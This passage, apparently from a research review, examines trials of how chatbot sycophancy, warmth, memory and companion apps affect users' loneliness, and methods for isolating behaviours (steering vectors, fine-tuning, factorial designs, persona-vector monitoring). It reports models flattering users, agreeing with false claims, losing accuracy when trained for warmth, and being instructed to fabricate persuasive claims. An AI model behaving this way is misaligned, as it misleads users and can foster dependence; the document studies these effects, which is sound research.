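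Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that people judge their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral arm, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic arm, the gap was 0.13 points, mainly because participants felt more understood by the chatbot, not less understood by their friends.

The advice itself could also have lowered people's satisfaction. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and showed less concern for others. A woman who follows such advice and refuses to help her brother move house may enjoy the next family dinner less. If the advice is the cause, a chatbot that gave better advice could make people feel understood without lowering their satisfaction. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the sycophantic chatbot both validated people and advised them differently.

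It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot. The researchers measured satisfaction and advice-seeking in the surveys between the first and the last, which participants without a chatbot didn't answer. Those participants did answer the first and last surveys, which covered feeling understood by others, humility and self-ratings, so a comparison with no chatbot is possible for these outcomes. In the main text, however, Ibrahim and colleagues compare the sycophantic arm only with the neutral one on them.

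Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the challenging one adds little evidence of harm. People felt more certain of their views with the sycophantic chatbot, but emotional well-being did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI advice. This is weak evidence that everyone is equally susceptible, because the trial was only just large enough to detect the overall effects it found. Detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

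### Graded doses of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking, their term for a set of behaviours that includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They controlled it in Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they added or subtracted at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The model behaved as usual at 0, was cold and formal at −1, and was intensely warm at +1. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength.

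The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, with about 400 at each dose. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a factorial design, the researchers also varied the topic (personal well-being or British policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end.

Testing five doses let the researchers draw a dose–response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship rose from the cold chatbots to a peak with the moderately warm one (about +0.5), then fell with the most intensely warm one.

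A trial of only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed this. Suppose average attachment at the five doses, from coldest to warmest, is 30, 36, 43, 48 and 44 points. The 14-point difference between the extremes suggests that less warmth always means less attachment. But a company that cut its chatbot's warmth from +1 to +0.5 would raise attachment by 4 points.

The true peak could lie somewhat to either side of +0.5, because Kirk and colleagues fitted cubic equations to only five doses. They also scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a dose of 0.28. If that is right, making a typical 2025 chatbot a little warmer would make users more attached to it, while making it much warmer might put them off. The estimate relies on a language model's ratings of single replies and assumes that warmth in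 other models affects people as it does in a steered Llama.

The rate of goodbyes also did not rise steadily with warmth, which explains why warm chatbots did not significantly raise the average rate. Moderately warm chatbots had the highest rate, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Those goodbyes may have meant something different. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

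### Liking, wanting and health

The table compares outcomes under the two warm doses with outcomes under the two cold ones, either averaged over the trial or measured at its end. The first eight rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100. The last two are in standard deviations, and positive numbers in those rows mean better health.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Yes |
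| Likeable | +5.4 | Yes |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Yes |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Yes |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | Yes |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | No |
| Social health | +0.04 | No |

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more. Over the same month, people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every arm, and it rose faster with warmer chatbots.

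Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", an idea from addiction research. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes more while enjoying them less. The evidence for a similar separation here is suggestive. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. The wish for future AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, since it concerns what people intend to do next. This wish was stronger after a month with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, whereas a single conversation made no significant difference a month later.

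The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness had risen or fallen. Liking fell while sadness rose for 23.0% of people, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one (about 4 percentage points), and one for every 11 people given a warm chatbot and personal topics instead of a cold chatbot and policy debates. The pattern is not a diagnosis of dependence, because the sorting ignores the size of the changes. A person whose liking fell from 80 to 79 and whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 would count.

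The null results for health are more informative than most because their confidence intervals are narrow. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to +0.10 for social health, which combines loneliness with contact and support from family and friends. The trial therefore rules out all but a tiny average harm from warmth within a month. It does so more firmly than the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which Fang and colleagues also found no significant effects of the assigned versions. The results don't rule out serious harm to a few people, because that would barely change the average.

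### A companion app against word games

Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika, a product that people can download, with the *New York Times* word games, so they tested all of Replika's features at once. Both groups did their assigned task on 6.6 days a week. Loneliness, like social health, did not differ significantly between the groups at any of the weekly surveys.

That rules out only fairly large effects. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. The earlier formula puts the smallest reliably detectable d at

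2.8 × √(2/77.5) ≈ 0.45

An effect as large as the one on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial could easily have gone unnoticed.

One difference was that the Replika users agreed more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. They averaged 1.95 out of 5 after one week, compared with 1.46 among the word-game players. The difference was similar after two weeks and no longer significant after three. It could mean that Replika encouraged people to seek company, or that it left them wanting company they didn't have. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

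Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while only 14 of the 65 Replika users had continued chatting. For the average recruit, Replika was less habit-forming than the word games. But researchers had assigned these people to Replika, and those who download a companion app because they want a companion may find it much harder to stop.

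### A supportive chatbot against a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can ease loneliness the way a person can. According to UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend.

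Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students expressed more empathy towards the human partners than towards Sam. Li suggests that looking after someone else may be what makes people feel less alone.

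Other differences between the arms could also explain the result. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students in the human arm exchanged contact details at the end. To test Li's explanation, researchers could compare Sam with a version that talks about its own troubles and lets the user help. That version would have to claim feelings it may not have, a behaviour that worries critics of companion apps.

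*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, appears to contradict Li and colleagues. It reports an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness as much as interacting with another person did, and more than anything else tested. The timing of the measurement may account for some of the disagreement. Li told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. In her trial, the students' mood was also slightly better after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks the students who chatted with Sam were no less lonely than the journal writers.

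The UBC trial suggests that chatbots could do harm without making anyone feel worse. A student who spends an evening chatting with Sam instead of texting a classmate misses out on the benefit of the classmate's company. The researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

### Memory, claims of feeling and encouragement to see people

Several trials have varied whether the chatbot remembers the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, one had summaries of the earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand.

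People noticed the personalization but did not feel closer to the personalized chatbots or accept more of the impossible suggestions used to test over-reliance. They felt closer to the chatbot with each day, whichever version they had.

The most worrying result was that, by the end of the week, people with the memory chatbot or the unpersonalized one were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with this information about the user feels more like a machine and is therefore less of a substitute for people. The trial had no arm without a chatbot, so the drop might have occurred anyway. The difference between the arms is better evidence, but after correction for multiple tests it was significant only for experts.

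One of their results shows how hard it is to vary memory alone. On the first day, people in the memory arm were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the unpersonalized arm (d = −0.35), although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The memory chatbot already had instructions on how to personalize its replies, and these probably changed its manner.

Kirk and colleagues' memory arms had about 1,000 people each and gave similar results. People rated the chatbot with memory 3.0 points closer to a friend than a tool, and rated AI in general 4.5 points more conscious. Memory had no significant effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their health. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot, one version of which could use data from the user's wearable device. Users of that version found it more personal and wrote more about their bodies,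 but did not use significantly more distress words. So far, there is little sign that memory by itself harms people within a month.

No trial of this length has separately tested the effect of a chatbot's claims to have feelings. Kirk and colleagues varied these claims together with humour and warmth, so their dose-response curve can't show how much the claims contributed.

There also seems to be no trial that randomly assigns some users to a chatbot that encourages them to see other people. One would be worth running because Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks had more in-person interactions than those who gave it up for a day (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and were still less lonely two weeks after the trial. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought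 from AI. A chatbot could encourage some of this by answering a question about a spreadsheet and then suggesting a colleague who might know more. Comparing it with the same chatbot without such suggestions would show whether people act on them.

### Where the trials agree

| Trial | People and length | What differed between arms | Effect on social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Lower satisfaction, same time with others |
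| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking | None detected |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika or word games | None detected on loneliness or social health |
| UBC | 296, two weeks | Fellow student, chatbot or journal | Loneliness fell only with a fellow student |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | What the chatbot knew about the user | More comfort asking experts in the questionnaire arm |
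| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Less loneliness, more contact in person |

None of the trials that compared versions of a chatbot found that one version made people lonelier or led them to spend less time with others. The clearest changes in loneliness came from replacing the chatbot with a person or taking AI away. This may mean that the time people spend with a chatbot matters more for their social lives than how it behaves. The trials are only roughly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues' participants were regular users who gave up a habit, whereas the other trials mostly added a few minutes of chatting to people's days.

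Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, even though half of the chatbots could remember earlier conversations. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants spent the month debating policy with a chatbot that argued for a fixed side, which gave it less opportunity to understand them. The two teams also used different models.

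### Whether early liking predicts later benefit

In these trials, people's early enjoyment of a chatbot poorly predicted whether it would benefit them. During a conversation, warm chatbots improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month and people's health was no better at the end. Sycophantic chatbots made people feel better after each session, but did not make them feel more understood by their friends or more satisfied with their company.

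Early liking did not reliably predict harm. Health hardly differed between Kirk and colleagues' doses, so no first-week rating could have identified a harmful dose. The topics people discussed came closest to showing such a link. In the first session, people liked the chatbot 3.9 points more if they discussed personal matters than if they discussed policy. After four weeks, the personal group's emotional health was slightly worse than the policy group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused damage, because compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group's emotional health was better and the personal group's was about the same. However, that comparison was not randomized.

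In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Researchers validate one by checking, across many comparisons, whether treatments that change the early measurement more also change the later outcome more. Kirk and colleagues' five doses, two topics and two memory settings make 20 combinations, enough for a first attempt at validation, but a month may be too short for differences in health to appear. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research methods, lists the typical length of a few weeks among the limitations of controlled trials because it makes them less realistic.

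Developers often train chatbots on preferences that people express after a single exchange. Kirk and colleagues point out that warmth is most appealing then, so these preferences overstate how much people will continue to like it and don't reflect the attachment that develops later. A company could partly correct for this by asking users again after twenty conversations, but their answers would still not show whether the chatbot had been good for them.

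## Changing one behaviour without changing others

A trial measures the combined effect of everything that differed between its arms. Instructing a chatbot to be warmer may also make its replies longer, less accurate and more agreeable, and may lead users to talk about different things. If users of the warmer chatbot became lonelier than the control group, the trial would show that the instruction caused this, but not whether warmth itself was responsible.

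Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in the OpenAI and MIT trial made it difficult to separate features of the voice, such as tone and expressiveness, from the content of what it said. The neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice, and people using the neutral voice asked for advice more often. A difference in loneliness between the two groups of users could therefore have come from the sound, the support or the subject matter. Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because an expressive voice could have helped people while something else in the same prompt harmed them.

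In a cleaner comparison, the trial's researchers randomly assigned people a chatbot voice resembling either a man's or a woman's, which changed the sound without changing the instructions. People assigned a voice resembling the opposite gender's ended up 0.17 points lonelier on the four-point scale. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the difference is larger than any the trial found between voice and text, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

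A company can act on the combined effect of several chatbot behaviours, but it needs to know the effect of each one if it hopes to keep the appealing behaviours and remove the harmful ones. A regulator would need the same information to write a rule about a single behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

Most researchers change a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model processes along with the conversation each time it replies. Prompts are cheap and work with commercial models, but they are imprecise. A model told to be "captivating" may tell jokes, ask questions, pay compliments or shorten its sentences, and the experimenter doesn't choose which. Users can also weaken the effect by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

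In fine-tuning, the experimenter collects example conversations, rewrites the replies in the desired style, and adjusts the model's weights to make the rewritten replies more likely. The model then behaves in the new way without instructions, but it may also change in ways the examples did not show.

A steering vector changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the simplest method, the experimenter runs the model on some examples that show a behaviour and others that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts:

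w = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

While the model is writing a reply, the experimenter adds a multiple of w to its activations h:

new h = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. But w contains every consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If the warm examples are 50 words longer on average than the cold ones, adding w may make replies longer as well as warmer. Matching the examples for length would help, but experimenters can only match features they have thought of. A large α can also make the text incoherent.

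Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on 10,169 prompts instead of taking a simple average. They chose steering over prompting because it let them control the dose precisely and was harder for participants to override. In their calibration study, coherence showed no significant trend across the doses. But warmth still affected how people saw the chatbot's other features. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points out of 100 more personalized. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so Kirk and colleagues had to use an openly available model far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

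### What training for warmth also changed

Fine-tuning can have large side effects even when researchers try to keep the content of the examples fixed. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o add empathy, validation and informal language, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers.

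Training chatbots to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher interpret this as increased sycophancy. But the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user suggested no answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to agreeing with the user.

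The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, so the training had not generally damaged their abilities. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to be less accurate. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. This adjustment could be biased because the training also changed the length, but it gives no sign that length explains much of the effect.

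As a better check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than the original models'. Training on rewritten conversations therefore doesn't cause many errors by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

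The researchers also tried putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of using them for fine-tuning. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. Prompts may have fewer side effects than fine-tuning, or they may have made the models less warm than fine-tuning did. A fair comparison would first adjust the two methods until people rated their replies equally warm.

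No users took part in these accuracy tests, but the results make it harder to interpret any trial that gives people a model trained to be warm. If people with the warm model make worse decisions about their health, the warmth may have made them less careful, or the chatbot may have given them more wrong answers. In the second case, a company could fix the problem by correcting the answers and keeping the warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve accuracy.

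### Checking for unintended differences

A manipulation check usually covers only the behaviour that researchers meant to change. Researchers should also check what they meant to keep the same, such as reply length, accuracy, agreement with the user and the number of questions asked. They can do this before the trial by sending the same few hundred messages to each version of the chatbot and comparing the replies. Because the messages are identical, any systematic differences in the replies must come from the chatbot.

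Conversations from the trial itself are harder to interpret because users react to the chatbot. If people confide more in a warm chatbot, its later replies may become longer and more sympathetic. These differences are partly an effect of the warmth rather than a separate change the experimenter made by accident, so adjusting for them would cause the same bias as adjusting for chatting time.

A check can also show that the arms did not differ as planned. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One version kept a steady, moderately formal style. Before each reply, the other received a new instruction, based on the user's last five messages, to match their use of pronouns, articles and similar small words. Users rated the steady version as more adaptive (4.14 versus 3.74 out of 5) and were more satisfied with it.

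Brandt and Wang argue that this reversal is a finding and not a failed manipulation check. They suggest that the constant adjustments made the chatbot seem inconsistent. That is plausible, but on average the two versions matched users' style about equally well. The adaptive version only kept the match from getting worse during the conversation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of changing a chatbot's instructions at every turn than about whether people like a chatbot that writes as they do.

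### Changing one feature of a fixed reply

Experimenters have the most control when they write one reply and change a single feature of it. For example, two people can read the same advice about a quarrel, but only one version starts with a compliment. Reviewers can compare the versions line by line to check that nothing else has changed.

Changing only one behaviour is harder in a live conversation, but researchers can divide the work between two models. One writes the reply, and the other rewrites it in a warmer or plainer style while keeping every fact and recommendation. Researchers still have to check the rewrites, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did by comparing a random sample of 50 with the originals. Even perfect rewriting guarantees matching content only in the first reply, since people may answer a warm message differently from a plain one.

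The same approach could solve the problem with the OpenAI and MIT voices. Fang and colleagues recommend that future studies separate the quality of the voice from the spoken content. A text model could write each reply, and speech software could then read it aloud in either an expressive or a flat voice. ChatGPT's older voice mode worked in these two stages. The conversation would probably feel less natural than with a model that handles speech directly.

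An experimenter can rewrite a chatbot's reply to change its praise or tone without changing its advice, but can't do the same for agreement. Telling a woman that she was right to skip her sister's wedding is different advice from telling her to apologize. An experimenter who varies agreement therefore has to vary the advice too, and can at best keep the length, tone and number of facts the same.

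### Factorial designs and their sample sizes

Suppose researchers use a factorial design, with a quarter of the participants using a chatbot that both agrees and praises, a quarter one that only agrees, a quarter one that only praises, and a quarter one that does neither. The main effect of agreement is the difference in outcomes between participants whose chatbot agrees and those whose chatbot doesn't, averaged over praise and no praise. Researchers can estimate the main effect of praise from the same participants, so they don't need a separate trial for each behaviour.

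The design can also show whether agreement has a different effect when it comes with praise. This is the interaction, a difference of differences:

interaction = (effect of agreement with praise) − (effect of agreement without praise)

Estimating an interaction takes many more people. Let N be the total number of participants and σ the standard deviation of the outcome. The main effect compares two averages, each based on N/2 people. The interaction combines four averages, each based on only N/4 people. The standard errors are

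main effect: √(2 × σ² ÷ (N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many people. A trial needs about 784 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3,136 for an interaction of the same size.

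An interaction of 0.2 would be large compared with a main effect of 0.2. For example, agreement would have an effect of 0.3 with praise and only 0.1 without it. If the effects were 0.25 and 0.15, the interaction would be 0.1 and the trial would need about 12,500 people.

A small factorial trial that finds no interaction is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Brandt and Wang also varied the picture that represented their chatbot. Some people had no picture, some chose one of seven animals, and some described a picture for an image generator to draw. Brandt and Wang found no significant interactions between picture and writing style, and they describe the effects as largely additive. But each combination had only about 27 people. For any two picture conditions, the trial could reliably detect only interactions of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most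 effects in chatbot research.

The pictures may have changed what people talked about as well as how the chatbot looked. People who chose a ready-made animal were more likely to talk about the AI system itself, a topic associated with lower rapport. Rapport averaged 3.96 out of 5 among people who had described their own picture and 3.53 among those who had chosen one. Neither group differed significantly from people with no picture, so it is unclear whether describing a picture improved rapport or choosing one reduced it.

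### Crossing agreement with compliments

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) used a factorial design to separate two parts of sycophancy. In the experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot either shifted towards the user's opinion or gave both sides throughout. Independently of this, its tone was either warm and complimentary or neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

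| | Gave both sides | Shifted towards the user | Effect of shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |

Agreement seemed less authentic when it came with compliments (−0.48) and more authentic when it came without them (+0.38). This interaction was significant (−0.86, p = 0.033), although shifting towards the user had almost no effect when averaged over the two tones (−0.05). If this holds up, the most obvious kind of flattery may put users on their guard, while a chatbot that quietly adopts their views may gain undeserved trust.

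The evidence for this is fragile. Judging by the published standard errors, neither of the two effects in the last column would be significant alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −1.65 to −0.07. Sun and Wang calculated that 128 people would be enough to detect a "medium" interaction, which in a 2 × 2 design means a full standard deviation. With 224 people, the smallest interaction they could reliably detect was 0.75 standard deviations, and the one they found was about 0.6. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. The conclusion about trust is weaker still, because it comes from a mediation analysis with authenticity as the mediator.

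The two features also overlapped. The prompt for the complimentary chatbots included "You're absolutely right!" as an example of praise, so a chatbot that was supposed to give both sides could tell users that they were right and then explain why they might be wrong. The complimentary prompt also called for conversational language, while the neutral prompt called for concise, professional language. Sun and Wang acknowledge that this mixes neutrality with formality.

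Sun and Wang's manipulation check suggests that users barely noticed the difference in tone. Users rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant, but with a standard error of 0.11 on each average, the p-value should be around 0.3. In an earlier test of the same prompts, the gap was 0.70.

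An experiment under way at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may separate agreement from flattery more cleanly. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers vary "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer towards the user's belief, separately from "verbal" sycophancy, which adds flattery and reassurance. Agreement is easier to control when the answer is a number. If the correct figure is 100 and the user guesses 60, the researchers can have the chatbot answer 90 or 80 without changing the rest of its wording. They have not yet published results on how these changes affect people.

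### Many features varied at scale

Political persuasion experiments have varied far more features and had enough participants to detect small effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. They told the models to persuade people on 707 political issues and randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. They measured persuasion, not harm, but their data show how much a single instruction can change.

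Chatbots given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts and evidence also increased the number of checkable claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25, and 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The extra persuasion could have come from the number of claims, their content or even their inaccuracy.

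Hackenburg and colleagues tested the last possibility by telling one model to use fabricated information. This did not make the model significantly more persuasive than the ordinary instruction to use facts did. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of what a really dishonest chatbot could do.

The researchers also crossed two kinds of training in a 2 × 2 design. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had been especially persuasive. In the other, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. Selecting replies increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation had no significant effect on persuasion but increased accuracy by 4.9 percentage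 points. They found no significant interaction between the two methods' effects on persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that packing conversations with information is a key source of AI persuasion, but the number of claims seems to explain only part of the effect. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Selecting replies added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The selected replies must also have differed in some other way, perhaps by containing better arguments. The huge sample let the researchers measure the side effects of each change precisely, but it did not prevent those side effects.

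### Whether researchers need to look inside the model

All the checks described so far examine what the chatbot says, and there is a simple argument that nothing else about it matters. Suppose two models, such as one following a prompt and one with a steering vector, would give the same replies with the same probabilities at every point in every possible conversation. A user's first message can't depend on which model she has, so the first reply has the same probabilities either way, and so does every message after it. The two models therefore produce the same conversations equally often and have the same average effect on loneliness or any other outcome.

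The argument is correct as long as "replies" includes everything that users notice, such as the voice, the speed and the product's name. But researchers can't test every possible conversation. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one reply out of 1,000, a test with 500 messages has a 39% chance of producing at least one example. Examining the model's internals might reveal a difference that the sample missed.

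*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement that may look the same in a reply. A model can say "you're right" to a user whose arithmetic is correct, and also to a user whose arithmetic is wrong, even when it would give the correct answer if asked neutrally. In a model's early layers, the activation patterns for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07.

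In a trial where users were always right, a chatbot that agrees with everything would affect them in the same way as one that agrees only with true statements, and the two would differ only once users made mistakes. Looking at activations might reveal this difference in advance, but so would making deliberate mistakes while testing the chatbot.

### Cleaner manipulations and early warnings

The best argument for using a model's internals is that they may help researchers change one behaviour at a time. Vennemeyer and colleagues built separate steering vectors for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user. In several models, strengthening or weakening one behaviour left the other two nearly unchanged. Sun and Wang attempted the same separation with prompts. But the steering vectors came from simple arithmetic and factual statements, not quarrels or personal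 worries. No published trial seems to have steered a chatbot's agreement and praise separately and then given it to people.

Other researchers have made such vectors easier to build. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), persona vectors are steering vectors that software derives automatically from a written description of a character trait. The textbook describes them as a way to control a model's character without retraining it, and adds that researchers have combined several to adjust more than one trait at once. *PERSONA* (2026) uses ten, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions.

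A single vector can still change several behaviours at once. In *PERSONA*, the vector for dependability covers being organized, disciplined, reliable and attentive to detail. If this vector made users rely on a chatbot more, researchers would not know which of these qualities was responsible. They could write narrower descriptions, but they would still have to test the replies to find out whether the vector had changed only what they intended.

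Persona vectors could also give early warning of side effects. According to the textbook, fine-tuning can introduce unwanted changes in character, and monitoring is another use for the vectors. Researchers could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract the original's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, and measure how far the difference extends along a sycophancy vector. A large shift toward sycophancy after training for warmth would be a reason to test whether the new model agrees with false claims.

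This monitoring covers only traits for which someone has built a vector, and a shift in activations may not change the replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found the side effects of warmth by asking the models questions. To show that monitoring adds something, researchers would need to find a side effect that it catches but a reasonable set of test questions misses, and show that the side effect matters to users. No trial with users seems to have done this yet.

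### Carrying results to a new model

Companies have already replaced many of the models in these trials, including GPT-4o. Results may not carry over even between versions with the same name. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believe were the same size and differed only in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

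Researchers can try to place old and new models on a common scale. Kirk and colleagues did this by scoring other models for relationship-seeking and matching them to the doses of relationship-seeking in their trial. The method needs only the models' replies, and it roughly predicts how attached people would become to a chatbot that was not in the trial.

The prediction could still fail because one score can't describe everything about a chatbot. Two models with the same warmth score might differ in how often they accept a user's mistaken belief. A better comparison would use several measures, such as warmth, agreement, accuracy and length, preferably from long conversations as well as single replies.

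Nobody seems to have shown that measurements of a new model's internals predict its effects on users better than its replies do. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise were separate inside several families of models, which suggests that the models organize these behaviours in similar ways. But a vector from one model can't simply be used in another with a different structure, and a shift of the same size may affect the two models' replies differently.

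Researchers could test whether a model's internals help predict its effect on users by running the same trial on ten models. They would use the results from nine to predict the tenth model's effect, first from the models' replies alone and then from the replies and internals together. They would repeat this with each model left out in turn. If adding the internals made the predictions more accurate, it would be worth measuring them before deciding whether a new model needs its own trial.

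## Company tests on live products

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, too many for academics to test each one in a trial lasting weeks. But the company runs its own randomized experiments, called A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), once a new version looks promising and has been through safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and sees how they respond.

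### What an A/B test records

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current version or a new one, usually without telling them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) describes an early example on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When someone started a conversation, the system randomly selected one of several methods for choosing replies, then recorded the conversation and the user's score. The researchers tested all the methods at the same time because different people talk to Alexa on weekdays and on holidays. They also discarded scores from anyone who had already rated the system, since a good first conversation might make someone more generous the next time. The comparison therefore covers only each user's first rating.

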